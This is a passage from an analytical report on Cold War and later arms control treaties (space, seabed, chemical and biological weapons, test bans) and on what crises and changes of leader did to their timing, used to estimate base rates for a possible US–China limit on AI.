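The treaty's wording was in question within a month of taking effect. On 3 November 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union had tested a "fractional orbital bombardment system". The weapon was designed to send a nuclear warhead of two to three megatons into a low orbit over the southern hemisphere, then fire a rocket to bring it down before it completed one orbit. It would have approached the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north.

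McNamara argued that the tests did not break the treaty because they carried no nuclear warhead, the vehicle came down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not ban development. Some members of Congress disagreed, and State Department officials objected privately that nothing in the text limited the ban to full orbits. The administration overruled the officials, and the department later said that even a test with a live warhead would have been legal, because the ban was meant for weapons stationed in orbit more permanently.

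This was a generous reading of a promise "not to place in orbit" any object carrying a nuclear weapon. The Space Review attributes that reading mostly to the administration's need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Weapons and Outer Space*, published in 1968, described the space agreement as "already crumbling". The agreement survived, but with a narrower meaning. SALT II would have explicitly banned fractional orbital missiles, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union abandoned its system in the early 1980s without putting a warhead in orbit.

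The same gap is still open. In 2021 the American air force secretary, Frank Kendall, said that China had tested a fractional orbital system with a manoeuvrable glide vehicle, which could carry a nuclear warhead, according to The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*.

### The seabed, the weather and blinding lasers

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 also required the superpowers to give up little. Both already had submarines that carried nuclear missiles and survived by moving, so a launcher fixed to the ocean floor had little appeal. The treaty bans such launchers but does not restrict submarines. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban all military uses of the seabed. Musto reports that the United States held out for a ban on nuclear weapons only, arguing that this would be easier to enforce. A full ban would also have threatened the network of underwater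 microphones that the US Navy used to track Soviet submarines.

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) of 1977 is a less clear case of a limit set in advance, because the United States had already used weather modification in war. From 1967 to 1972 it seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes, with doubtful results. The convention forbids hostile changes to the environment only if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, so it may still allow small-scale cloud seeding. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but either superpower could have vetoed action against itself there.

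The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers came closer to stopping a weapon that armies were about to deploy. The US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable one that could damage eyes. The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but permits "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily. CNAS credits much of the protocol's success to this exception, since armies can still disable an enemy soldier with a laser. But the protocol is weaker evidence about great-power rivals, because governments agreed on it after the Cold War.

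CNAS also argues that early bans are easier in one way, because no part of the military yet depends on the weapon or lobbies to keep it. But governments do not know how useful the weapon will become, and some will refuse to give up something that might win a war. Negotiators may also guess wrongly about how it will develop, so CNAS expects early bans to work better if they describe a weapon's purpose and avoid technical details.

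An early ban on bombing from the air shows how a limit can fail once a weapon becomes useful. In 1899 the great powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By the time governments met to renew the ban in 1907, aeroplanes were flying, and France, Germany and Italy were among the powers that declined to sign. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911.

### Whether the limits have held

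The ban on weapons in Antarctica has held well. The United States inspected two Soviet stations in 1964, and Klotz found in 1990 that no inspection up to then had raised doubts about compliance with the arms control rules. By February 2020 the parties had carried out 60 inspections. In 2020 an American team visited three stations, including one that China was building, and found no weapons or military equipment.

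Countries are much worse at complying with the duty to report their activities. CSIS found that only 10 of the 29 countries with full voting rights had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Inspectors also can't easily tell whether dual-use equipment has a military purpose, since an antenna that receives data from a research satellite may also receive data from a military one. China's Antarctic research facilities play an important role in its rivalry with the United States in space, according to *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research centre.

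The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is under more pressure. In February 2024 a leak from Mike Turner, then chair of the House intelligence committee, revealed that American officials believed Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. According to The Strategist's *A nuclear sword of Damocles in orbit*, the White House responded that the weapon would be based in space and would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Russia denied the allegation, and in April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

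Media reports linked the programme to Kosmos-2553, a satellite that Russia launched in 2022 into an orbit with unusually high radiation, according to Live Science's *US military confirms weapons in orbit* (2026). Russia said it was testing electronics, but American officials replied that the radiation there was too weak for such tests. Nobody has shown publicly that this or any other satellite carries a nuclear weapon. The "honor system has held so far", according to Scientific American.

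Other countries have no reliable way to check whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon. A Secure World Foundation report on a May 2026 meeting in Geneva notes that the ban has no verification mechanism. The physicist Danagoulian (2025) describes one possible method. Fast protons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field would knock neutrons out of the uranium or plutonium in a warhead, and a small detector on another satellite could pick them up over a week from about four kilometres away. Experts told Live Science that flying so close for so long could look like spying or an attack. They also said that a workable system would need the inspected country's cooperation, which a state hiding a weapon would have good reason to refuse.

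In September 2026 the American air force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons". No American official had publicly acknowledged this before, according to Smith's *Meink* (2026). China urged the United States to stop preparing for war in space. Meink did not specify the kind of weapon, but nothing suggests that they are nuclear, and if they are conventional they do not breach the 1967 treaty. So the treaty has not kept all weapons out of orbit, though as far as anyone can tell it has kept out the kinds it names.

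### Disinterest or foresight

On one view, these treaties banned only what states had little interest in doing. Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* comes close to this view for outer space. It finds that the 1967 treaty did little to prevent military competition there, partly because all the major powers preferred to keep their freedom of action. CNAS similarly concludes that bans on taking weapons into new places, such as Antarctica or the moon, have succeeded only when the weapons had little military value there and the limit was clear.

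The best support for this view comes from weapons that neither side had yet deployed but at least one badly wanted. In October 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead without making such an offer. Neither side had deployed missiles with several separately aimed warheads when the SALT talks opened in 1969, but the United States valued its lead in the technology, and SALT I let both sides deploy them.

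| Weapon | Did either superpower have it? | Did either want it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | No | Yes, both | No talks |
| Weapons in Antarctica, 1959 | No | Hardly | Banned |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–67 | No | A few American officials | Banned |
| Missiles with several warheads, 1969–72 | Tested, then deployed by the United States from 1970 | Yes, both | No limit until SALT II in 1979, which never took effect |
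| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | No | Hardly | Banned |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | The United States had tried cloud seeding | Hardly | Large-scale use banned |

These six cases are not a random sample, but they separate two conditions that usually occur together, acting early and having little interest in the weapon. The hydrogen bomb and missiles with several warheads were not easy to limit, even before deployment. The rivals' interest in a weapon predicts the results much better than timing does.

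The other view is that the treaties closed off options that became attractive later. Orbit supports this better than Antarctica, where no great power has shown much desire to put weapons. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sought a loophole that would let the United States develop nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit, but the treaty's explicit mention of nuclear weapons closed it. When The New York Times reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon was planning such a system, State Department officials concluded that it would violate the treaty. In the 1980s American weapons laboratories worked on a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to destroy missiles in flight. Stationing it in orbit would have been illegal, but it never worked well enough for the government to have to choose between deploying it and keeping to the treaty.

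The value of nuclear weapons in orbit has also changed. In July 1962 an American nuclear test called Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The United States now depends heavily on satellites for its military power, so a nuclear weapon in orbit could be an effective way to cripple American forces, even though it was a poor way to attack a city. Using one would also destroy the attacker's own satellites, which gives Russia and China a strong reason not to. If the American allegation is true, Russia wants the weapon anyway, but deploying it would at least openly violate a treaty that Moscow signed.

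Early bans can therefore matter later, but they are poor evidence that rivals will give up something they already prize, as the United States and China prize AI. A base rate for AI should probably exclude the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties. Excluding them reduces the count of binding limits the superpowers placed on themselves from 14 to 11, or 0.24 a year, and lowers the Poisson chance of at least one in five years from 79% to 71%. The share of five-year windows with a limit falls much further, from six in nine (67%) to four in nine (44%). The first limit still counted is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, signed 16 years into the superpowers' rivalry.

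## Chemical and biological weapons: bans on arms already held

The great powers have sometimes agreed to give up weapons they already had. Both superpowers had built biological weapons before they signed a treaty banning them in 1972, and each still held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons when they agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them. The biological treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. The chemical ban took two decades longer, but it has inspectors, and its members have destroyed every stockpile they declared.

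### The Hague declaration and the First World War

At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The promise applied only to wars between states that had accepted it, and it lapsed if any other state joined the fighting. Britain accepted it only in August 1907, according to a UK Foreign Office notice (1907). The United States never did, so the obligation would have ended when it entered the First World War in 1917, even if everyone had respected it until then.

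On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French and British lines. CNAS puts the number of French troops killed or injured at 6,000. Britain and France protested, and Germany replied that the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles. The canisters were not projectiles, but Germany had already fired shells filled with chemical irritants, unsuccessfully, at the British in October 1914 and at the Russians in January 1915.

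Britain released its own chlorine at Loos five months after Ypres, and both sides soon fired gas shells without legal excuse. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead. CNAS argues that the declaration failed because in 1915 no government knew how little gas would achieve. All were desperate to break the stalemate, and Germany feared that France would use gas first. Like the ban on bombs from balloons, the gas declaration failed once the weapon looked useful.

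### The Geneva Protocol and the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or keeping them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it, which made it a promise not to use these weapons first. The Soviet Union read it that way and went on developing biological weapons, according to *Russia Biological Overview*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

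By the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They used almost none of it on European battlefields, even while destroying each other's cities. Britain planned to gas any ports that a German invasion force captured, where dockworkers would have no masks, and the United States considered using gas in an invasion of Japan. Germany murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers, so moral revulsion is a poor explanation for its restraint in battle.

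### Challenge inspection and the 1993 Convention

The superpowers' agreement of June 1990 would have cut each side's chemical weapons to 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2002. It never took effect, partly because a global treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, overtook it. The convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts if a state intends it for a forbidden use, however it is delivered. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, traces this rule to the disarmament conference of 1932–34.

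Inspectors routinely visit chemical plants and watch the destruction of weapons. Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state can't refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may use "managed access", negotiating what the inspectors see. It can cover equipment, lock away papers and limit chemical tests to substances relevant to the treaty, but it must then make a reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way.

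In 1984, when Soviet agreement seemed unlikely, the United States proposed inspections with very few limits. The Soviet foreign minister, Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987, a few months after Gorbachev had made a similar change of position on missiles. American officials then had to consider letting foreign inspectors into their own secret sites, and they became less keen. Managed access resolved this problem, and it is a practical answer to the transparency-security trade-off.

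The United States was also giving up less by then, because Congress had already ordered in 1985 that most of the ageing American stockpile be destroyed. President Bush still wanted to keep 2% of the stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty, and he dropped that condition only in May 1991.

Chemical companies helped negotiators write protections for trade secrets and hosted trial inspections. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they also had sales to protect, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. In 1997 the American industry's trade association warned that failing to ratify could cost the industry as much as $600 million a year in sales. The companies would probably have fought inspections if they had expected only costs from them.

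No government requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, despite serious accusations of cheating. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but governments also seem to have feared the political damage if they accused another state and inspectors found nothing.

### Destruction and continued use

On 7 July 2023, the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon at a plant in Kentucky. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, confirmed that this was the last weapon from any member's declared stockpile (OPCW 2023). It reported that inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000, so the former rivals accounted for more than nine-tenths of the total. Both finished after 2012, the treaty's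 deadline even with the longest extension it allowed.

The word "declared" matters because a government can hide weapons from inspectors, as Syria's did. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Bashar al-Assad's government kept some weapons back and carried out more gas attacks. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, after Assad's fall, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs from the Assad years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

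Russia's compliance is also in doubt. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the US State Department found Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria in breach of the convention. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called for inspections of suspect Russian sites after a European finding that Russia had killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chemical weapon. Russia denies such charges. Assassinations require so little poison that a state could destroy 40,000 tonnes under inspection and still hide enough to kill its opponents.

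### Nixon's renunciation and the 1972 Convention

The biological ban began with a unilateral decision. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ordered the government to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It renounced all biological warfare, including the use of germs that only incapacitate, and restricted its biological programme to defensive research. This restriction still allowed work on offensive aspects of germ warfare where defence required it.

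Nixon argued publicly that biological weapons could have massive and uncontrollable consequences. Officials also thought them unreliable, because germs take days to act and their effects depend on the weather. Nuclear weapons already deterred a major attack, and the United States had little interest in perfecting a cheap weapon that poorer countries might copy. Critics were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam at the time, and the memorandum exempted both from the limits on chemical weapons.

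Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons until 1971, when it agreed to separate them. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress, reports that the superpowers removed provisions for on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The United States could accept a treaty without inspections fairly easily because it was already destroying its own stocks and would give up nothing more by signing.

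### The secret Soviet programme

Around the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight reserve plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and systems to deliver them. Most estimates of its staff range from 25,000 to 60,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?*. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the programme, put the number at about 70,000, a figure that Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* repeats.

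*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the best explanation of why Moscow did this. The older Soviet programme had stagnated, and some officers thought it useless. Soviet biology was also far behind the West's. A leading biologist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, won money for genetic engineering by promising new weapons. Brezhnev left military decisions largely to the defence ministry. Its officers tended to copy any new American technology, and they expected to keep the programme secret.

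Many of them may also have believed that the United States was still cheating. Soviet officials who toured a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that American work continued. Until 1971, American agencies had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says the false reports may have reinforced Soviet suspicions, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that they did not affect the decision.

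These explanations are partly guesswork. The Soviet archives on the subject are closed, and the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed were not cleared to know how leaders made the decision. Zilinskas suggests that generals wanted germs to use on Americans who survived a nuclear war, but Leitenberg notes that the Soviet delivery systems could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska, so Europe and China are more plausible targets.

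Western intelligence was too poor to catch the violation early. By 1984 the United States had formally accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive programme, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, but the details came from a laboratory director who defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as 15 times to close the programme. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about it, but he denied that it existed. He did let inspectors into Soviet missile sites, so a change of leader may be enough to make inspection acceptable for one weapon and not for another.

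Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia agreed that September to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996, and three laboratories remained closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Russia now denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme. The US State Department charged in 2005 that Russia still had one (Arms Control Association, 2005). The department has also said that China had a programme until at least the late 1980s and that nobody ever verified its end (The Washington Times, 2025). China joined the convention in 1984, so on the American account it too was in breach for several years.

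### The rejected protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, members of the biological convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare important laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The American rejection ended the talks, though Tefera and colleagues blame "major powers" in general for blocking the protocol.

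The American objection had some merit. A state needs large plants and stores to fight a war with nerve gas, but it can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample, in equipment that also makes vaccines, and quickly destroy the evidence. American drug and biotechnology companies also worried much more about losing trade secrets than the chemical industry had. But even weak inspections might have made a programme with 40 to 50 facilities harder to run, and without the protocol, members face no inspections.

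### Military value, retaliation and stigma

Three explanations for restraint recur in writing on these weapons: the weapons were not very useful, the enemy could retaliate in kind, and people found them abhorrent.

Low military value helps explain why the United States gave up biological weapons so easily, and why it gave them up before chemical ones. It explains much less about the Soviet Union, which expanded its biological programme after Washington had judged such weapons nearly worthless. Low value also does not always lead to disarmament. A former Soviet general told American interviewers that chemical weapons were only a secondary means of war, but that Moscow could not concede superiority in them. Gas is also more useful against some enemies than others. It slows trained troops by forcing them to fight in masks, but it can kill large numbers of people who have none.

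Fear of retaliation fits the record of gas attacks better:

| Conflict | Could the target reply with gas? | Significant use of gas |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against France and Britain, 1915 | Within months | Yes |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No | Yes |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | Hardly | No |
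| Egypt in Yemen, 1960s | No | Yes |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Not at first | Yes |
| Syria's government against rebels, from 2013 | No | Yes |

The pattern is suggestive, but the table leaves out wars in which a state with gas chose not to use it against an enemy without any. For example, the United States used no lethal gas in Korea. Germany is the clearest exception in the other direction, since in 1915 it used gas against two industrial powers that were certain to catch up.

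The threat of retaliation explains why states did not use gas, but it is a reason to keep the weapons rather than ban them. In 1969 the United States kept its chemical stockpile so that it could retaliate. It could give up biological weapons because it could rely on nuclear weapons instead. The Soviet biological programme could not deter anyone because hardly anyone knew about it.

Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither usefulness nor cruelty fully explains the special status of gas, since high explosives also cause terrible wounds. In his view, repeated prohibitions from 1899 onwards made gas something governments had to justify, unlike an ordinary shell. Schelling made the related point, which CNAS develops, that "no gas" was a simple line both sides could recognise without negotiating. Limits on bombing cities, by contrast, depended on judgements about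 targets and accuracy, and broke down after German aircraft hit central London by mistake.

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) puts less weight on international norms and argues that restraint in the Second World War depended mostly on the culture of each country's armed forces. Armies whose approach to war had never included gas did not prepare seriously to use it. The German navy, which believed in attacking merchant ships with submarines, soon ignored the rules against doing so. The German case supports Legro's argument, because a government that killed people in gas chambers was not restrained by a taboo against gas.

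Stigma affected what governments were willing to admit. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs if an enemy used them first. Zilinskas reports that the leadership considered this a serious indiscretion, because Moscow claimed to be working only on defences against such weapons. After 1972 the stigma and the treaty gave Moscow a stronger reason to hide the programme, but it did not stop the work.

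### Desirability and feasibility

The CNAS report by Scharre and Lamberth combines these explanations in a two-part framework. The desirability of a ban depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horror, which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of instability. Its feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply and check that others do, and how many states have to join.

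| Factor | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low against protected troops, higher against others | Low to Washington, high to Moscow |
| Horror | High | High |
| Clarity | Good, with disputes over tear gas | Good for weapons, poor for research |
| Ability to check | Fair for large stockpiles | Poor |
| States needed | Many, but two held most of the stocks | Many, and any advanced laboratory could matter |

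The framework correctly suggests that a chemical ban would be easier to enforce than a biological one. But the superpowers signed the biological ban first, 18 years before their agreement on chemical weapons. Washington could easily sign a treaty that nobody could check because it had already given up its biological weapons, and Moscow could because it did not intend to comply. Feasibility therefore seems to be a better predictor of whether states will comply with a ban than of whether they will sign one.

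CNAS calls the two bans among the most successful ever, while acknowledging the Soviet violation. But it judges agreements by whether they restrain behaviour, and by that test the biological convention failed for about 20 years with the Soviet Union, one of its two most important members. The framework is also easier to apply in hindsight, because an American official in 1972 who thought biological weapons had little value would have expected the Soviet Union to think the same.

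### Counting the two bans

The biological convention counts as a success if the forecast is about signature, but not if it is about compliance by both superpowers. Leaving the convention out changes the base rate only slightly. The number of binding limits between the superpowers, excluding those on Antarctica, space and the seabed, falls from 11 to 10, and the Poisson chance of at least one new limit in five years falls from 71% to 67%. The share of five-year windows with a new limit stays the same, because the superpowers signed other limits between 1972 and 1976. The wait for a ban on biological weapons, however, depends heavily on which event is counted. The convention was signed 32 years after the weapons were first used in 1940, but Soviet or Russian compliance took at least 52 years, if it ever came. A forecaster who cares about what states do therefore needs a separate estimate of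 whether they will keep a limit after signing it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not belong in a count of agreements between great-power rivals, because governments signed it after the Cold War. It is still useful evidence about how to design inspections, since the superpowers agreed on much of the principle behind them before 1991. The US–Soviet agreement of 1990 barely belongs in the count, because the rivalry was nearly over. Counting the convention instead would place the first limit on making and keeping poison gas 78 years after Ypres rather than 75.

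## Crises, changes of leader and the balance of power

The superpowers signed no limits on weapons from 1947 to 1958, but they signed eight in the 1970s. Limits were no more frequent after frightening crises or changes of leader than at other times, although these are two of the usual explanations for such bunching. The third is a more equal balance of power, and limits were much more frequent once the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear forces. However, satellites were also improving in those years, so the balance of power may not have caused the increase.

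### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The two countries probably came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

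The Cuban missile crisis explains the US-Soviet hotline well. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent coded telegrams home through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger. Schelling and others had proposed a direct link before the crisis, but neither government had treated it as urgent. A hotline was also easier to agree on because it cost little and limited no weapons.

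The test ban had a much longer history. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, more than twice as powerful as its designers expected, dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat and made all 23 of its crew ill. India called for a halt to testing the next month. Researchers later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened formal talks on a ban in October 1958, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest against testing. Discussions of a limited ban took place amid the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba (Bonin 2016, *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*).

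The main obstacle was underground testing. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but Moscow feared that inspections would be used for spying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from seismology. Soviet negotiators had already proposed three inspections in July 1960 and later withdrawn the offer, so Khrushchev's offer was not a new concession prompted by the crisis.

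The governments avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks. The treaty also dealt with the protesters' main complaint, fallout, because underground tests release little of it. The weapons laboratories could keep testing, and the superpowers set off well over a thousand more nuclear explosions underground.

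This solution, a limited test ban, had been proposed before the crisis. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Moscow rejected both proposals, then accepted a limited ban on 2 July 1963.

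The Cuban missile crisis may well have changed Khrushchev's mind about a test ban. On the day it ended, Kennedy wrote to him that they should give priority to a ban. But both countries had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China, which opposed the treaty, had become public. The crisis probably hastened an agreement whose main terms already existed.

### Crises without an early limit

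If crises lead to arms limits, there should be more examples than the Cuban missile crisis. The table shows how long the superpowers took to sign another limit after each of nine periods of high tension, measured from the period's end or peak.

| Crisis | Next limit | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin blockade, ended May 1949 | Antarctic Treaty | 10.6 |
| Korean War, ended July 1953 | Antarctic Treaty | 6.3 |
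| Suez and Hungary, November 1956 | Antarctic Treaty | 3.1 |
| Tank standoff in Berlin, October 1961 | Limited Test Ban | 1.8 |
| Cuba, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban | 0.8 |
| Invasion of Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | Seabed Treaty | 2.5 |
| Middle East war and American nuclear alert, October 1973 | Threshold Test Ban | 0.7 |
| Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | Certain Conventional Weapons | 1.3 |
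| NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow, November 1983 | INF Treaty | 4.1 |

A limit followed within a year of two of the nine crises (22%). A date picked at random between 1947 and 1990 had a 31% chance of being followed by a limit within a year. After the Antarctic Treaty, the figures are two of six crises (33%) and 41% of dates. One of the two limits, the Threshold Test Ban, had little to do with the Middle East crisis that preceded it and perhaps should not count. There are too few crises for these differences to mean much, and other people would choose a different list. But the record gives no reason to raise a one-year forecast just because a crisis has occurred.

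The Korean War did produce an arms control agreement, if the term is defined more broadly. Vaynman treats the 1953 armistice, which created a demilitarised zone, as arms control. But the Soviet Union did not sign it, so it doesn't count as an arms limit between the superpowers.

Crises have also delayed or prevented agreements. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris, and the summit collapsed along with hopes for an early test ban. Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in 1968 just before the superpowers were due to announce the SALT talks, and the talks did not open until November 1969. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any realistic chance that the Senate would approve SALT II.

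### How doubt about a rival can help

Vaynman's theory explains the timing of agreements differently, through domestic political volatility. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest can make a rival's future policy harder to predict, even if nobody knows whether it will become friendlier. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty creates openings for arms control, although political scientists usually associate it with conflict.

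In the theory, a state is most uncertain when it sees a 50% chance that its rival has strong incentives to cheat. At 10% or 90%, it is fairly sure what kind of rival it faces. An example with invented numbers shows why the middle of this range matters. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 4 without monitoring, 2.4 with light monitoring and 1 with heavy monitoring. Light monitoring itself lowers the state's payoff by 0.2, and heavy monitoring lowers it by 0.8. Having neither an agreement nor informal restraint is worth zero.

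| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value without monitoring | Value with light monitoring | Value with heavy monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 2.26 | 1.80 | Informal restraint |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.20 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Heavily monitored agreement |
| 90% | −3.30 | −2.06 | −1.40 | No agreement |

If a state sees a 10% chance that its rival will cheat, monitoring isn't worthwhile, and the two can rely on an informal understanding. If unrest or a new government raises that chance to 25%, a lightly monitored agreement becomes the best choice, which Vaynman calls hedging. A state that puts the chance at 90% wants no agreement at all, but if a new leader in the rival country lowers the estimate to 50%, a heavily monitored agreement becomes worth trying. Vaynman calls this risking. The state insists on inspections because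 it still thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not.

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders wondered whether American policy was changing too, but acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

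The treaty did not depend on trust between the two sides. The Soviet Union was already violating the ABM Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Egel and Vaynman point out that the two governments did not resolve their disputes over Soviet violations until 1989.

Vaynman also applies the theory to rivalries beyond the superpowers, including those between Egypt and Israel and between India and Pakistan. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, after food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel. India and Pakistan agreed on measures to reduce nuclear risks in the 1999 Lahore Declaration, but they were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir within months, which shows how little a hedging agreement may achieve.

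### The statistical evidence for volatility

The case studies could have been chosen because they fit the theory, so Vaynman also tested it on data covering agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007, in the 2014 dissertation that led to the book. The analysis compares pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing, so it isn't limited to successful negotiations.

Vaynman measures volatility in two ways: changes of executive or cabinet, and demonstrations, riots or strikes. A logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event, tests whether volatility makes a pair more likely to sign an agreement. Further regressions test whether it affects how much monitoring the agreement contains. The analysis also accounts for other possible influences, such as the balance of power and the cost of monitoring.

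The dissertation found that, after controlling for other influences, both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely. Their effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence than a list of famous treaties signed by new leaders, because it includes the many changes of leader that did not lead to an agreement.

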